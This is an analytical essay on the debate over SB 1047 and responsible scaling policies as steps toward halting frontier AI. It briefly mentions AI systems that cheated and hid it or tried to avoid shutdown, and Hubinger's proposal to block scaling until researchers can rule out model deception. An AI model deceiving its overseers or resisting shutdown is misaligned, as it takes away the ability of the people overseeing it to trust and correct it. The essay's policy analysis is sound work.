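Elmore and De Simone (2024) called SB 1047 a landmark bill that would help set a benchmark for AI safety, decrease existential risk and promote safety research. They published their appeal, *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047!*, on 12 August, three days before the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state, was due to decide whether the bill could advance. They asked readers to email the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, and its vice-chair, Kate Sanchez, and to phone their offices on 13 or 14 August to ask that the bill advance without being watered down.

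The claim about existential risk concerned the bill's direct effect. The appeal also included a political argument, that Californians had "a unique opportunity to inspire other states to follow suit". It did not mention a pause.

In the first version, Elmore (2024) wrote that the committee might kill the bill by not advancing it before 19 August, and mistakenly blamed misinformation and lobbying by big technology companies for leaving it "currently stalled" there. A reader on LessWrong called this extremely misleading. The committee routinely sets aside bills that would cost the state more than $150,000 and decides on them later, and SB 1047 was one of many waiting. The organisers changed the text to say that lobbying might weaken or kill the bill.

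Readers then argued about whether the mistake had been dishonest. Someone on the campaign's side replied that it had hurt the campaign, because people who trusted the 19 August deadline might have phoned too late, after the hearing. A critic answered that the error was still biased in a predictable direction, and that mistakes which regularly favour one's own side should be called something worse than sloppy. Others thought the argument distracted from the bill.

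The corrected warning was accurate. On 15 August the committee advanced the bill with amendments that weakened it, so the callers got half of what they had asked for. Nobody can tell how much the calls contributed. A former political staffer who commented on the appeal said that politicians respond to calls because few people contact an office about most issues, so a large number of messages stands out. Elmore doesn't seem to have given up on the weaker bill, since on 20 August she was still helping a reader open the campaign's email templates.

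One LessWrong user who phoned that week wondered whether supporters had missed an opportunity. Offices mostly count calls for and against, so they ignore a caller's more detailed opinions. Still, if 300 people had all asked to keep one particular clause, it might have survived, but people worried about extinction had never agreed on which clauses mattered most.

### The steps MIRI recommended

MIRI had given the Senate a list of useful measures nine months earlier, in a November 2023 statement by Bourgon. He wrote that the government ideally needed a new office with the power to license frontier development. In the interim, he proposed requiring companies to run tests and report them to the AI Safety Institute, which could stop development if it found a national security emergency. He warned against requiring only the reports, because a company that has to report every test it runs, but doesn't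 have to run any, has a reason to stop testing.

Much of the list concerned hardware, because leading models are hard to build without large numbers of expensive chips. A registry would record the location, ownership and purpose of advanced chips. Congress would fund research on verifying whether a computing cluster was being used to develop AI. It would also study whether to require or encourage companies to keep powerful chips in large data centres where governments could enforce rules. Eventually an international alliance would confine frontier hardware to a limited number of monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Bourgon wanted these measures so that humanity could still choose, "as a united people", to refuse dangerous kinds of AI development.

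SB 1047 would have supplied weaker versions of some of these measures:

| MIRI's recommendation in 2023 | How it could serve a halt | Nearest equivalent in SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for frontier development | Officials can refuse permission | None |
| Compulsory tests, with results reported to a government institute | Officials learn when a model is dangerous | Tests before use or release; a compliance statement up to 30 days after release |
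| Power for the institute to stop a project | Officials can act quickly | The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction |
| Registry of advanced chips | Officials know where large training runs could take place | Owners of large clusters keep records about certain customers |
| Research into verifying how clusters are used | Countries can check that others have stopped | None |

The bill avoided the trap Bourgon had described, since it required companies to run tests as well as report on them. But it lacked the licences he considered ideal. Its supporters Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, pointed to the lack of a licensing regime as a sign of moderation and called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

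MIRI stayed neutral on the bill in its newsletters. MIRI's *September 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described what the bill did, who supported and opposed it, and that prediction markets gave it about a 50 per cent chance of becoming law. MIRI's *October 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported the veto without saying whether MIRI regretted it. The same issue did criticise another group's plan to prevent smarter-than-human AI for twenty years, because MIRI wanted a halt to last until humanity was ready, however long that took. US tax law limits how much a charity like MIRI can lobby, which may partly explain why it took no side on a pending bill.

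Yudkowsky was giving interviews about extinction while SB 1047 was before the legislature and the governor, but no statement by him on the bill from that time is easy to find. There is also no obvious public response to the veto from PauseAI US.

### Precedents and definitions

Elmore and De Simone's claim that other states would follow California is one of the stronger claims in the stepping-stone argument. It has held up fairly well, even though Newsom vetoed SB 1047. According to Pluribus News' *Newsom signs California AI safety bill*, when Newsom signed a narrower law a year later, New York's legislature had already passed a similar bill and legislators in Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan had introduced others.

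It is less clear how copies of a state law would lead to a halt. In *California Governor Vetoes AI Safety Bill* (2024), the law firm Covington & Burling thought SB 1047 would probably have become a national standard in practice. If the biggest developers had followed California's rules everywhere, a second state with the same rules would have added little protection. American states also can't sign a treaty with China. The precedent would have had to influence Congress or foreign governments, and the appeal didn't explain how.

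A better argument is that a partial law gives legislators terms they can use in later laws. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* compared AI laws to fire safety rules for restaurants. A new rule is fairly easy to pass if the law already defines restaurants and officials already keep track of them, but much harder if it has to define them first. The commenter thought that President Biden's executive order on AI mattered mainly because it had introduced terms such as "model weights" and "compute thresholds", and that SB 1047 would have laid a similar foundation.

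A halt would certainly need to define which models it covers, as SB 1047 did. A legislature could have turned SB 1047 into something like PauseAI's proposal by lowering the compute threshold to a tenth of its level, deleting the minimum cost, and replacing the duty to take precautions with a ban on training. The first two changes would have been simple edits to the definition. Campaigners and companies disagree about the third, and having the definition ready would not have settled that disagreement.

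Another commenter pointed out that the EU AI Act already set a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and imposed duties on developers of models above it. Lawmakers therefore already had an example to copy. An American statute might still have been useful, because a president can cancel an executive order without Congress, as Donald Trump did with Biden's in January 2025.

The choice of what to regulate may matter more than the exact threshold. Newsom preferred rules based on how people use AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the danger comes from creating highly capable systems, so rules about particular uses would apply too late. He feared that California would now impose a growing list of use-based restrictions that did almost nothing to prevent extinction. If he was right, SB 1047 could have helped advocates of a halt by establishing that the law may impose duties on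 developers before anyone uses their models.

People who back the same law as a first step can want different things to follow it. Jack Clark of Anthropic also called the bill "a promising first step", in a statement that Mowshowitz quoted. Clark thought that published safety policies, with some way of checking that companies followed them, were a prerequisite for "a large and thriving AI industry". He wanted a law that would let the industry grow safely, while Elmore wanted one that would lead towards a pause, and nothing in the text of SB 1047 favoured her next step over his.

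### Shutdown and delay

The bill's "full shutdown" requirement seems most relevant to a halt, and it drew some of the fiercest criticism. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that developers would be reluctant to build on a model that someone might switch off. She expected academic and public-sector researchers to suffer disproportionately, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

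The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a university that had downloaded a model and ran it on its own machines could have kept using it. This answers much of Li's objection, but it also makes the provision less useful for halting AI. Li's objection was stronger for people who used a model through the developer's servers, because a shutdown would have cut them off.

The requirement could still have had some practical value, because a company that has worked out how to stop a training run can more quickly obey an order to stop. But SB 1047 would not have given anyone the power to issue that order to the whole industry.

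There is also little sign that the bill would have bought time. The free-market think tank CEI said in *California's SB 1047 Won't Address Existential Risks From AI* that the bill was unlikely to have any meaningful effect on existential risks. Some of the bill's supporters produced evidence that points the same way, though they were rebutting claims that it would devastate the industry. In *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story*, the blogger Scott Alexander looked at how the stock market reacted to the veto. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 per cent chance of becoming law the day before. If investors agreed, share prices should already have reflected a third of whatever damage they expected from the bill, and the veto should have reversed that effect. The shares of Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 per cent on average, the same as the NASDAQ index.

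Mowshowitz found a similar result for 17 September, when the bill's chances on one prediction market fell from 46 to 20 per cent and share prices hardly moved. A law that costs AI companies almost nothing probably doesn't slow them much, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped for a delay.

This test can detect only large effects. Suppose the law would have reduced Nvidia's value by 3 per cent. The veto would then have raised its shares by 1 per cent, which ordinary daily movements could easily hide. Share prices also reflect expected profits, which might barely change if a rule delayed every company by the same few months. The bill's text provides a better reason to expect little delay. Writing a protocol and improving security might have taken months the first time, but a company could have done much of that work while it prepared the training run, and later models would have needed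 less of it.

### Practice for a movement

The campaign for the bill may have been more useful than the bill itself. Alexander argued that it had won allies on the left, who had suspected people worried about extinction of secretly promoting the technology companies. He also argued that it had forced both sides to state their positions in public, so that nobody could later deny having dismissed the danger. Alexander supported the bill himself, and his account relies on anonymous sources among its supporters, but there is independent evidence that the bill was popular. The polling group AIPI worked with Dean Ball, a prominent opponent, to write a neutral question, and Californians supported the bill by 62 per cent to 25, with 53 per cent of Republicans in favour.

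Supporting SB 1047 was different from supporting a halt. Most voters had probably thought little about the bill, as Mowshowitz acknowledged. Some of the organised supporters also had other priorities. The actors' union worried about AI copying its members' voices, and one of the three sponsors contributed the idea of a state computing cluster where academics could train AI models. Campaigners for a halt who supported the bill were therefore also supporting a plan to give more people the means to train AI.

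After the veto, some supporters wondered whether to join unions and critics of disinformation in backing a much broader bill. Ball and Mowshowitz both advised against supporting a law in order to damage the industry. That advice is harder to accept for someone who thinks the industry is about to cause human extinction, since they would welcome almost anything that slows it down. But allies who want protection from deepfakes might be satisfied with a law about deepfakes and leave the coalition before anyone discusses halting AI development.

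The skills did carry over to a later campaign. In May 2025 a US House committee approved a provision that would have banned state and local AI regulation for ten years. Elmore and De Simone (2025) opposed it with the method used the previous August, asking Americans to call and email their senators. They said that preemption might be acceptable if they could trust Congress to regulate AI properly, but that Congress had shown little interest in doing so. PauseAI US was now defending states' power to pass partial laws, and its hope of inspiring other states depended on that power.

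### One demand in public

PauseAI, the international organisation, has explained more fully how a movement that wants a pause can help with lesser measures. In their 2026 strategy paper, da Rui and Fournes argued that a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand. Their demand is a pause, eventually secured by a binding treaty. But they also said the people they organise would be useful for "any serious safety policy", because politicians respond to voters who care about the subject. The paper does not represent the views of PauseAI US.

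They illustrated the problem with a partly invented story about a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing, believes it and does nothing, because no voter has ever written to her about AI. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, a real member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group and asked for more public support.

Da Rui and Fournes listed five conditions for a pause:

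- visible public support;
- agreement among experts and other influential people;
- political will in several major powers;
- a policy that is ready to implement;
- the ability to turn a sudden event into political action.

PauseAI works on public support, political will and readiness for sudden events. It leaves most of the expert persuasion and policy drafting to others, including ControlAI and MIRI. A partial law could supply definitions and enforcement methods for that policy, while the campaign for it trains volunteers to act when a crisis makes a pause possible.

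This division of labour lets PauseAI keep its message simple without opposing every bill that falls short of it. There is still little evidence that this works, and the paper was also a fundraising appeal from an organisation whose funds were due to run out in October 2026. The paper also doesn't define a "serious" policy. Elmore and De Simone asked legislators not to water SB 1047 down, but didn't say when the bill would become too weak to support. Campaigners who never set such a limit give legislators little reason to keep the strongest clauses.

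### Whether asking for less costs credibility

If an activist tells a legislator that AI will probably kill everyone, and then that companies should write safety protocols, the legislator may reasonably doubt that the activist believes the first claim. Soares makes a version of this objection. One reply comes from Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI. He accepted that the bill might look hopelessly flimsy to someone with Yudkowsky's views, but thought that serious people take a useful step when they can get one (*In Support of SB 1047*). Similarly, a patient who needs an operation will still take a drug that helps a little, without anyone concluding that the illness is mild.

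The comparison works only if the patient also keeps asking for the operation. Bourgon did this in 2023, when he asked senators for both his smaller measures and a worldwide agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI. A senator could have accepted every smaller measure and still known that MIRI wanted more. The August 2024 appeal said that SB 1047 would reduce existential risk, but not that the appeal's lead author thought much stronger action was necessary, so the objection applies more strongly to it.

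Campaigners who see a bill as a first step towards a larger aim have a tactical reason not to say so in public while it is before the legislature. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, suspected that some opponents objected less to the bill's contents than to the possibility that it was the first step towards shutting down AI development. Campaigners who described it that way would have confirmed those fears while Wiener was trying to win votes by calling it a light-touch measure.

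The phone calls probably did little harm to anyone's credibility. One LessWrong user called Wicks's office, explained the matter badly and admitted to being unable to vote. The office said only that it would record the call as support. An office that counts calls this way can't notice a gap between what callers believe and what they request, or learn why they are afraid. Leaders who want legislators to consider a halt therefore have to explain the danger to them in some other way.

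## The argument that a mild bill hides the danger

A legislator who hears only a modest request may never learn how frightened the person making it is. In the summer of 2025, Nate Soares argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that a mild bill can even convince people there is nothing much to fear. His main example was SB 1047.

### His advice to the drafters

Soares is friends with some of the people who helped draft SB 1047. While they were working on it, he advised them to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction and that preventing it would take strong, enforceable rules. He wanted more than a few extra restrictions in the same bill. In the comments under his post, he explained that he wanted the drafters to present it as a response to "a looming danger", cite the scientists and industry leaders who had described that danger, and design the provisions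 to match, though he did not list those provisions. His rule of thumb was roughly to write as though the whole world already knew how reckless the race to superintelligence was.

The final bill would have required companies to produce protocols, audits and annual statements, and it never mentioned extinction. Soares argues that people judge the size of a problem partly by the proposed remedy. If everyone were about to die, he asked, why would anyone put forward a bill about annual reports? A listener who has also heard the warnings about extinction will notice that the bill doesn't match them. "People can often tell when you're being fishy," he wrote. The listener then looks for a more familiar explanation, such as that big companies want rules to keep out their competitors. Soares thinks this is why politicians treated SB 1047 as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry.

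This argument combines two effects that a mild bill can have on different people. Those who know that the drafters fear extinction can notice the mismatch between that fear and the bill and become suspicious, while those who don't know will probably take the bill at face value and conclude that paperwork can manage the danger. Soares seems to believe that both happened. He blamed SB 1047 for reinforcing the false ideas that serious people don't talk about AI killing everyone and that annual safety reports would deal with the problem pretty well. He judged the bill's effect on the debate to be "somewhere between neutral and quite bad", depending on how many later events one attributes to it.

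He calls this kind of understatement cowardice, referring to the content of what people say rather than how politely they say it. He wrote that if a car is hurtling towards a cliff, it is a bit cowardly to suggest a talk about "gravity risks" when you could shout "stop". He has the same complaint about people who fear superintelligence but talk to officials only about terrorists making bioweapons. At a dinner in late 2024, he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought, but they went no further than saying that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could begin in as little as three years.

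The dinner shows that caution can be unnecessary, but it is weak evidence that bluntness persuades anyone, because the official already believed in the danger. The origin of SB 1047 is a slightly better example. According to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a woman worked out her pitch on the car ride to Wiener's office, explained AI risk to him, and heard a few months later that he had taken her words to heart. Her direct explanation therefore helped produce the bill that Soares considers too timid.

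Soares is open to some partial measures. He would be happy for a campaigner to fully explain their fear of human extinction to a senator, accept that the senator disagrees, and offer to work together where their interests overlap. Bourgon's 2023 statement to the Senate meets that standard.

### The price of a blunter bill

Soares recalls telling the drafters that his approach would make the bill less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he said this memory might be hindsight, since a few years had passed. By 2025 he had no firm view about the bill's chances. He noted that Newsom had vetoed the real bill, so a different one might look like the better choice in retrospect. That is true, but drafters have to choose the wording before they know what the governor will decide.

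Losing votes would matter much more to the moderate in the earlier model than to the pessimist. Suppose a mild bill has a 50 per cent chance of becoming law, a blunt one has 20 per cent, and both would reduce the risk equally once in force. Soares would say the last assumption is unfair to the blunt bill, which he thought much more likely to matter if it passed. The pessimist expected the law to add 0.45 of a percentage point to the chance of survival, so a 30-point drop in its chance of passing takes away about 0.14 of a point. The blunt bill makes up for this if the franker debate raises the chance of a halt by about the same amount. The moderate expected the law to add 3.6 points, so the same drop takes away about 1.1. The debate would then have to raise the chance of a halt by more than five points, from 10 per cent to over 15, to make up for the loss.

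A person with Soares's beliefs can therefore think the attempt was worthwhile even if the bill is defeated. The drafters may not have shared those beliefs, or may have thought that a law that passed would improve the debate more than a defeated bill could.

### What Cruz and Vance were talking about

Soares quoted two Republicans to show that politicians had misunderstood the bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had warned that regulation would make the country fall behind China in AI. J.D. Vance had said that regulations would "entrench the tech incumbents that we actually have" and make life harder for new companies. Neither quotation mentions SB 1047 or California, and Soares gave no dates for them.

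Improve the News dates Vance's remark to 17 July 2024, when he was a senator from Ohio and had just become Donald Trump's running mate. The remark probably comes from a Senate hearing on AI and privacy six days earlier. Citizen Portal, summarising what appears to be the same hearing, reported that Vance considered the safety concerns valid but feared they would lead to overregulation that favoured established companies. The legislation under discussion was federal. SB 1047 was still in the California Assembly, so if Vance had it in mind, he was reacting to the stronger version from before the August amendments.

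Cruz was making the argument about China before SB 1047 existed, so the bill can't have started his opposition, though it might have hardened it. In a statement for a September 2023 hearing, five months before Wiener introduced the bill, he warned against letting fear of new technology "make us less competitive against China", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*. At the July 2024 hearing he criticised President Biden's executive actions and proposals in Congress, according to the committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*. MeriTalk reported that the state AI law he attacked by name was Colorado's, which he said required audits to make sure that algorithms met diversity goals.

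In a speech at a committee session in late July 2024, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz said that warnings about extinction lead to regulatory capture. He said that wealthy AI entrepreneurs hype their inventions as dangerous, their former employees go into government and write the rules, and the companies applaud a new bureaucracy that will prevent everything from disinformation to "the entire annihilation of the human race". He also said the exaggeration would make Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov laugh.

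This is a problem for Soares's explanation. He thought politicians suspected regulatory capture because they had not understood that the subject was extinction, but Cruz understood the extinction claim and suspected regulatory capture because he found it absurd. Many of SB 1047's opponents in California seem to have reacted similarly. Kohler and Klaus (2024) reported in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that opponents thought the bill was the product of "alarmist fantasies", which suggests they did not see it as routine industry regulation.

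The speech gives some support to the idea that mismatches make people suspicious. Cruz distrusted companies that called their own products a threat to humanity and kept selling them. But that mismatch was between what the companies said and what they did, and a stricter state bill could not have removed it.

Soares also named two Democrats, Newsom and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and said the bill might have hardened their position against doing much. They are better examples because both opposed SB 1047 itself. Both sides can use Newsom's veto message. His complaint about stringent standards suggests that he would have vetoed a stricter bill too. His worry about a false sense of security is close to Soares's own fear, though Newsom was thinking of smaller models. Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, so his position can't have hardened far.

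Republicans were also divided over Cruz's effort in June 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) listed four Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, among his most ardent opponents. If SB 1047 turned Republicans against state AI laws, it did so unevenly.

Soares and his friends also disagreed about what Cruz and Vance said in 2025. In January, Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity. Some of the friends heard only mockery, but Soares was pleased that Cruz had begun to think about the danger. Vance, by then vice president, read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may kill nearly everyone. An interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because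 China might not pause too. Soares thought Vance was engaging with the real issue, while some of his friends heard a commitment to a suicidal race. A Californian bill could not have answered Vance's objection, even if it had described the danger frankly.

### Objections from people who share the worry

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research group Redwood Research, was Soares's main critic in the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thought a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and that fewer people would have called it a step in the right direction. He asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger, since the AI companies and venture capitalists who had lobbied against it surely would not have. Soares repeated that he had wanted a different kind of bill, not just a stricter one, but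 did not name anyone who would have switched.

The votes also don't show that weakening the bill won anyone over. Only one state senator opposed the stronger version, but nine opposed the weaker one. Lobbying had grown over the summer, so the amendments may well have prevented a worse result, but they clearly did not satisfy the bill's opponents.

Shlegeris also thought SB 1047 was worth supporting regardless of the conversation it started. He wrote that it would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, even though it fell far short of all the regulation he wanted. He disagreed that its supporters had lacked courage. The people he knew who had worked on it, he said, would happily say it was ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints that might reduce extreme risks. Soares found even that statement evasive. He argued that "risks" suggests something unlikely, so a speaker can use the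 word to imply a small danger one day and a large one the next.

Some people choose the milder wording because it matches what they believe. One commenter, who put the risk at around 25 per cent, would not say that AI development "should stop" without explaining how, because a badly designed stop could make matters much worse. The commenter compared making such a call to the way Iranian leftists confidently said that the Shah's regime had to end, without knowing what would replace it. Soares's charge of cowardice applies only to people who privately believe something more alarming than they say. Many backers of SB 1047 did not expect extinction by default, so a moderate bill accurately reflected their views.

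Shlegeris and Soares agreed that by 2025 officials in Washington had become more receptive. Shlegeris attributed the shift in the Overton window, the range of positions people can voice in politics without being dismissed, almost entirely to better AI. Soares thought better AI was only part of the cause. He said that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place before two advances that changed how people discussed AI, OpenAI's o3 model and the Chinese company DeepSeek's breakthrough. In his experience, stories of AI systems that cheated and hid it, or tried to avoid shutdown, persuaded people at least as much as new capabilities did. He also credited campaigners who had spent two years explaining the danger bluntly to members of Congress.

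Another commenter, who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023, remembered the period differently. Attempts to include the word "extinction", or even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), had met remarkable resistance behind the scenes, and pushing too hard would have backfired. The commenter said that by 2025 entire government offices took the subject seriously, and that the biggest single cause was *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays about the approach of superintelligence. If this is right, Soares's advice was good for 2025 but not for 2023, when the bill was being drafted.

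A commenter in the thread who had spent about a year at PauseAI used to think that people could join for any reason and would come to worry about extinction later, as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when PauseAI got its material into Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group of 80,000 people, nobody responded, and its media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The commenter now thinks PauseAI should put extinction at the front of everything it does, including protests about smaller issues. When PauseAI protested against Google DeepMind for breaking a safety pledge, its signs and speeches gave extinction as a major reason to care. PauseAI's experience gives some support to Soares's claim that a more palatable argument isn't always more popular, though state legislators may respond differently from artists on Facebook.

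Others doubted that listeners find a modest request suspicious. One commenter wrote that in normal politics, someone who wants to end most carbon emissions can still vote for solar subsidies, and people who don't think climate change is very important may support the subsidies too. Another said that politicians care about what a bill will do, and know of many laws whose main effects the sponsors never mentioned or even denied.

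### A similar fear outside the movement

People who don't particularly fear superintelligence can also think a weak law is worse than it looks. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that mainly wants AI companies to disclose their training data. They had admired SB 1047 when Wiener introduced it, but on 23 August 2024, after the amendments, they wrote in *California SB 1047* (Eleveld and Jaisimha, 2024) that the technology lobby had turned it from a watchdog into a lapdog. They feared that if it passed, legislators would ignore AI in future sessions, in the misguided belief that it "took care of all that".

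They overstated how much the bill had been weakened. They wrote that the attorney general could now sue only after a model had caused harm, but the final text still allowed fines for a violation that created an imminent danger, and a court could order a company to stop. They also hoped that California would build on the bill if it passed. So within a few paragraphs they argued both that a first law leads to more laws and that it prevents them.

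These activists worry that a mild law could crowd out further work on AI. Legislators have limited time, and passing a law with "AI" and "safety" in its title gives them an excuse to move on to something else. This could happen even if nobody noticed a mismatch between the bill and the danger, and even if every supporter had described the danger frankly. The frankness Soares recommends would not prevent it unless it also produced a stronger law.

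Shlegeris asked who would have preferred a tougher bill. Eleveld and Jaisimha are also a partial answer, since they became less supportive as the bill got weaker. But they had no vote in the legislature, and the investors and companies opposing the bill had far more money.

### Two readings of one veto

A friend of Soares who had helped write SB 1047 thought events had proved Soares's advice "dead wrong". The friend believed the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker. Kohler and Klaus's account partly supports this. They thought the bill attracted controversy in part because its first version threatened penalties for perjury and used unfamiliar legal language, and they advised supporters of safety regulation to write future bills with this in mind. Soares thought the same events showed that the drafters' cautious message had failed.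 He conceded that he and his friend had each found support for what they already believed, so the evidence "didn't actually discriminate between our views".

The two views are also largely compatible, because the friend was talking about what would have passed and Soares mostly about what would have improved the debate. Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 in 2025, as the friend's theory predicts, but that doesn't count against Soares, who had accepted that a milder bill might be easier to pass.

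Soares thought the reception of his book was better evidence. He and Yudkowsky had asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The friend from SB 1047 said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, but still wasn't sure that the bill should have been blunter, because what worked in 2025 might not have worked in 2023. Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, and the members of Congress who praised it privately would not do so in public. Endorsing a book is also much easier than voting for a law that your donors oppose. The LessWrong reader who chose the post for the site's curated list found its argument only moderately convincing for reasons like these, and asked for research into which messages work on which audiences.

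An experiment on legislative staff or voters could test these theories against each other. Each person would hear one of two warnings, that AI might help terrorists or that it might kill everyone, and then read about one of two bills, requiring either annual reports or a government licence. Researchers would ask how dangerous they think AI is, how much they trust the speaker, and whether they support the bill. If the drafter is right, the licensing bill will get less support whichever warning people hear. If Soares is right about fishiness, people who hear that AI might kill everyone and then read about annual reports will trust the speaker least. And if mild remedies make a problem look small, people who read about annual reports will rate AI as less dangerous than those who read about a licence, whichever warning they hear.

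Testing Shlegeris's claim about capabilities would require a different comparison. If better AI, rather than campaigning, changed minds in Washington, officials who never met a campaigner should have changed their views about as much as officials who did. ControlAI has met hundreds of lawmakers, who could be compared with the many similar lawmakers who have never heard from it. However, those who agreed to a meeting may have been more open to the argument from the start.

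No experiment of this kind can show whether legislators lose interest once a mild law is in force. SB 1047 can't show it either, because Newsom vetoed it. The best evidence would be whether legislators, in the years after they pass such a law, propose stronger ones and talk more openly about extinction, or tell campaigners that they have already dealt with AI.

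## The argument that safety rules license further scaling

A company that has met every requirement of a safety law can tell its critics that it is building AI in the way the public asked for. Some campaigners who want a halt to AI development therefore object to partial measures, arguing that rules for building dangerous AI make building it look acceptable.

### From condition to permission

Suppose a rule forbids companies to train models above a certain level of ability unless they have installed certain safeguards. A company that has installed them can treat the rule as permission to train. Before the rule existed, an opponent could complain that nobody had shown the model to be safe, and the company had to argue that it was. Now the company can reply that it met the standard, and the opponent must persuade people that the standard is wrong, which is much harder to do in a slogan.

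Soares objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a mild bill hides the danger. But safety rules can make further scaling seem acceptable even to people who see the danger clearly. A senator might accept that AI could kill everyone and still feel reassured because a company had passed tests meant to prevent it.

SB 1047 would have given companies a fairly weak defence of this kind, because each company would have judged its own models and signed its own statement of compliance, without approval from any official. The licences that Bourgon wanted in 2023 would have given them a stronger one, because the government itself would have granted approval. The government could also have refused, so campaigners who ask for licensing accept a greater risk of legitimising further scaling in return for that power.

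Even a small effect would worry the pessimist in the earlier model, for whom a slight fall in the chance of a halt outweighs the law's direct benefit.

### The dispute before Bletchley

The argument over whether safety rules legitimize further scaling began with company policies, before SB 1047 existed. Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the summit at Bletchley Park. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the summit, the company promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures. The British government liked the idea enough to make "responsible capability scaling" one of nine subjects on which it asked seven companies for their policies.

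In *Taking control*, Andrea Miotti and his colleague Akash Wasil (2023) called voluntary commitments an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of extinction. They proposed a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI and a global cap on computing power. ControlAI, which they represented, spent its first weeks trying to stop the summit from endorsing scaling policies. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes these policies as "ostensibly cautious" and claims that they would have let companies scale "without limits or guardrails". That was unfair to Anthropic's policy, which included a promise to stop, although Anthropic would decide when the promise applied.

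ControlAI also takes credit for the summit's communiqué not endorsing scaling and for the prime minister's refusal to use the term when asked. It offers no evidence that its campaign caused either.

Connor Leahy, whose company Conjecture had given rise to ControlAI, joined the argument in October 2023 in a post with Gabriel Alfour. *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* accused people in AI safety of disguising their real beliefs about the danger and calling it strategy. Soares made a similar accusation against the drafters of SB 1047 two years later.

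Some critics disliked the name "responsible scaling policy". Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* includes the complaint that the name implies that responsible scaling is possible, since otherwise the policy would have nothing to govern, and that an AI company should normally keep scaling. Under the standard definition, a policy specifies what abilities a developer "is prepared to handle safely". Mowshowitz thought the definition should refer instead to what the developer claims it can handle.

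On 31 October, the day before the summit, Soares wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now." He would have given every company's policy an F, though he thought some were much better than others and ranked Anthropic's first.

But he didn't want companies to withdraw the policies. He thought it was good for them to name conditions under which they would pause, as a first step towards not advancing at all. He objected that companies planned to keep scaling unless something went wrong, and that even the most careful ones were vague about what that would be. He would have been much less worried if they had promised not to scale unless they really needed to, and had listed what would count as needing to. A company that couldn't tell whether a condition applied would then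 wait, whereas under the existing policies it would keep scaling.

### The defence that scaling policies are pauses

That October, Evan Hubinger published the best-known defence, *RSPs are pauses done right*. Hubinger was an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy and had earlier spent three years at MIRI. He argued that calls for a pause were too vague to act on. He reasoned that people who want a pause presumably have some condition in mind for ending it, so they should ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy.

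Hubinger's plan began with companies promising to stop scaling when their models reached specified abilities, and to resume only after meeting specified safety targets. Governments would then turn these promises into law. He thought researchers could already test fairly reliably whether a model would be able to do something dangerous if it tried, but could not yet test whether it would try. He therefore wanted the policies to openly leave the safety test for models capable of taking over unspecified. Until researchers learned to understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception, the law would block companies from scaling further.

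He expected companies to agree because they give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. He wrote that even people who wanted a permanent stop would probably do best to follow the same route and ask for thresholds that were "essentially impossible to meet".

Paul Christiano, who led the research group that defined the term "responsible scaling policy", also expected the policies to help bring about regulation. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting rules that would often lead to temporary pauses. He and Hubinger both argued for the policies as a step toward law.

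Soares had considered a requirement close to Hubinger's final test, under which companies would have to demonstrate that they understand their models before scaling further. He doubted that a regulator could judge such demonstrations, and thought the requirement wasn't worth having if it interfered at all with a complete and lasting halt. Their deepest disagreement is probably about how a hard test would work in practice. Hubinger expected it to function as a pause, while Soares expected regulators to accept bad answers.

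Other critics thought the policies were weak even by ordinary risk-management standards. *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* compared them with ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, and described them as "overselling and underdelivering".

### What became of the thresholds

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023. Some changes were routine, but several loosened requirements that the company found hard to meet or measure.

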